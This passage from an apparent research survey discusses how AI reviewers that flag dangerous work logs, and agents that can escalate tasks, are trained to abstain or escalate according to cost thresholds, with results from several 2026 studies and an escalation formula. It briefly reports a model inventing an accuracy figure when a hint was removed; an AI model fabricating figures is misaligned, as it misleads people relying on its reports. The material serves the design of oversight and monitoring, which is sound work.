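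When the researchers removed the hint, accuracy fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. With any figure in that range, the formula's result is to act in every case at ratios of 2 and 4 and to escalate in every case at 8 and above. A program that used only the ratio could do the same, so the 84% is hardly evidence that the model could pick out the risky cases. At a ratio of 4, the model's accuracy was between 48% and 68%.

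The true chance of danger in a real work log is unknown, so a reviewer has to estimate it. Fine-tuning on worked arithmetic doesn't teach the reviewer how to do this. If another component supplied a reliable estimate, a line of software could make the comparison without mistakes.

Experiments without a supplied probability have had little success. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer or abstain according to the threshold in the prompt. The model did not follow new thresholds consistently, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A version trained at four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test Moon specified in advance, mainly because its decisions often disagreed with the rule used to train it.

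In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning. Each prompt stated a threshold τ. A correct answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one scored −τ and "I don't know" scored 0, so answering had a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeded τ. They trained at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested at 65% and 85%. As a control, they trained another version on the same prompts with the reward threshold fixed at 75%. If the model had learned to use the stated threshold, it should have beaten this control, but the comparison was inconclusive. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might have worked better.

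The same study also tried the later threshold. Terven and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a separate copy to estimate how likely each of the original's answers was to be correct. Software showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this method answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% when the software used the original model's recalibrated confidence. The share of answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

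The selector, trained and calibrated only on TriviaQA, scored worse than always abstaining on a second set of questions, NQ-Open. Moon had similar trouble with a threshold on recalibrated confidence. A 75% threshold calibrated on TriviaQA did worse on other questions than offering the models the reply "I abstain". Developers who calibrate a reviewer on planted logs run the same risk if real logs look different.

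A later threshold doesn't always give the best decisions, even on familiar questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models, each for a single penalty, and Moon notes that these models beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. A company whose cost ratio never changes may therefore get better decisions by training for that ratio, as long as the training doesn't collapse.

### Reviewers that report and agents that act

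If a reviewer can state a probability of danger, the best default is to train it with an ordinary proper score, recalibrate it on logs that resemble real ones and let software apply the cost ratio. When the ratio rises from 19 to 50, somebody lowers the threshold from 5% to 2%. Two departments with different ratios can use the same reviewer, and anyone can audit the threshold because it is a number in a program.

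*TACIT-Switch* (2026) uses this arrangement for an agent that can hand a task to a stronger model. The system first estimates a score for how much the task needs handing over. Developers account for costs only when they choose the cut-off for that score, using a separate set of tasks. Because they choose the cut-off by its results, the score can be useful without being a calibrated probability. Developers could set a cut-off on planted logs in the same way, after weighting the logs to match the real base rate.

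An agent that only acts is harder to control. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands without ever stating a probability, so software has nothing to compare with a threshold. Developers can often solve this by making the agent stop at certain steps and report one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out a rule for a junior agent that can pass its task to a senior one. Let b be the probability that the junior agent will succeed if it carries on, and q the probability that the senior would succeed. Escalating costs γ, failure costs L, and each of the junior's remaining n steps costs κ. Carrying on has an expected cost of nκ + (1 − b)L, and escalating costs γ + (1 − q)L, so the junior should escalate when

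b < q − γ/L + nκ/L.

With γ = 1, L = 20, a senior who never fails and no steps left, the threshold is 95%, as in the self-doubt rule described earlier. If the senior succeeds only 90% of the time, the threshold drops to 85%, because escalating no longer guarantees success. If ten steps remain at a cost of 0.05 each, it rises by 2.5 points, because handing over the task avoids those steps. Software can recalculate the threshold at every checkpoint, which would be hard for a model that struggles to compare two numbers in its prompt.

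Some agents can't stop to report, for instance because the decision comes inside a long chain of actions. For them, the cost ratio has to be in the training reward, with the precautions described in the previous section. Stating the ratio in the instructions and leaving room for reasoning is also worthwhile, since it takes little effort and helped both models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested. But developers should rely on the instructions only if planted cases show that the agent's decisions change correctly with the ratio. Otherwise each ratio needs its own training run.
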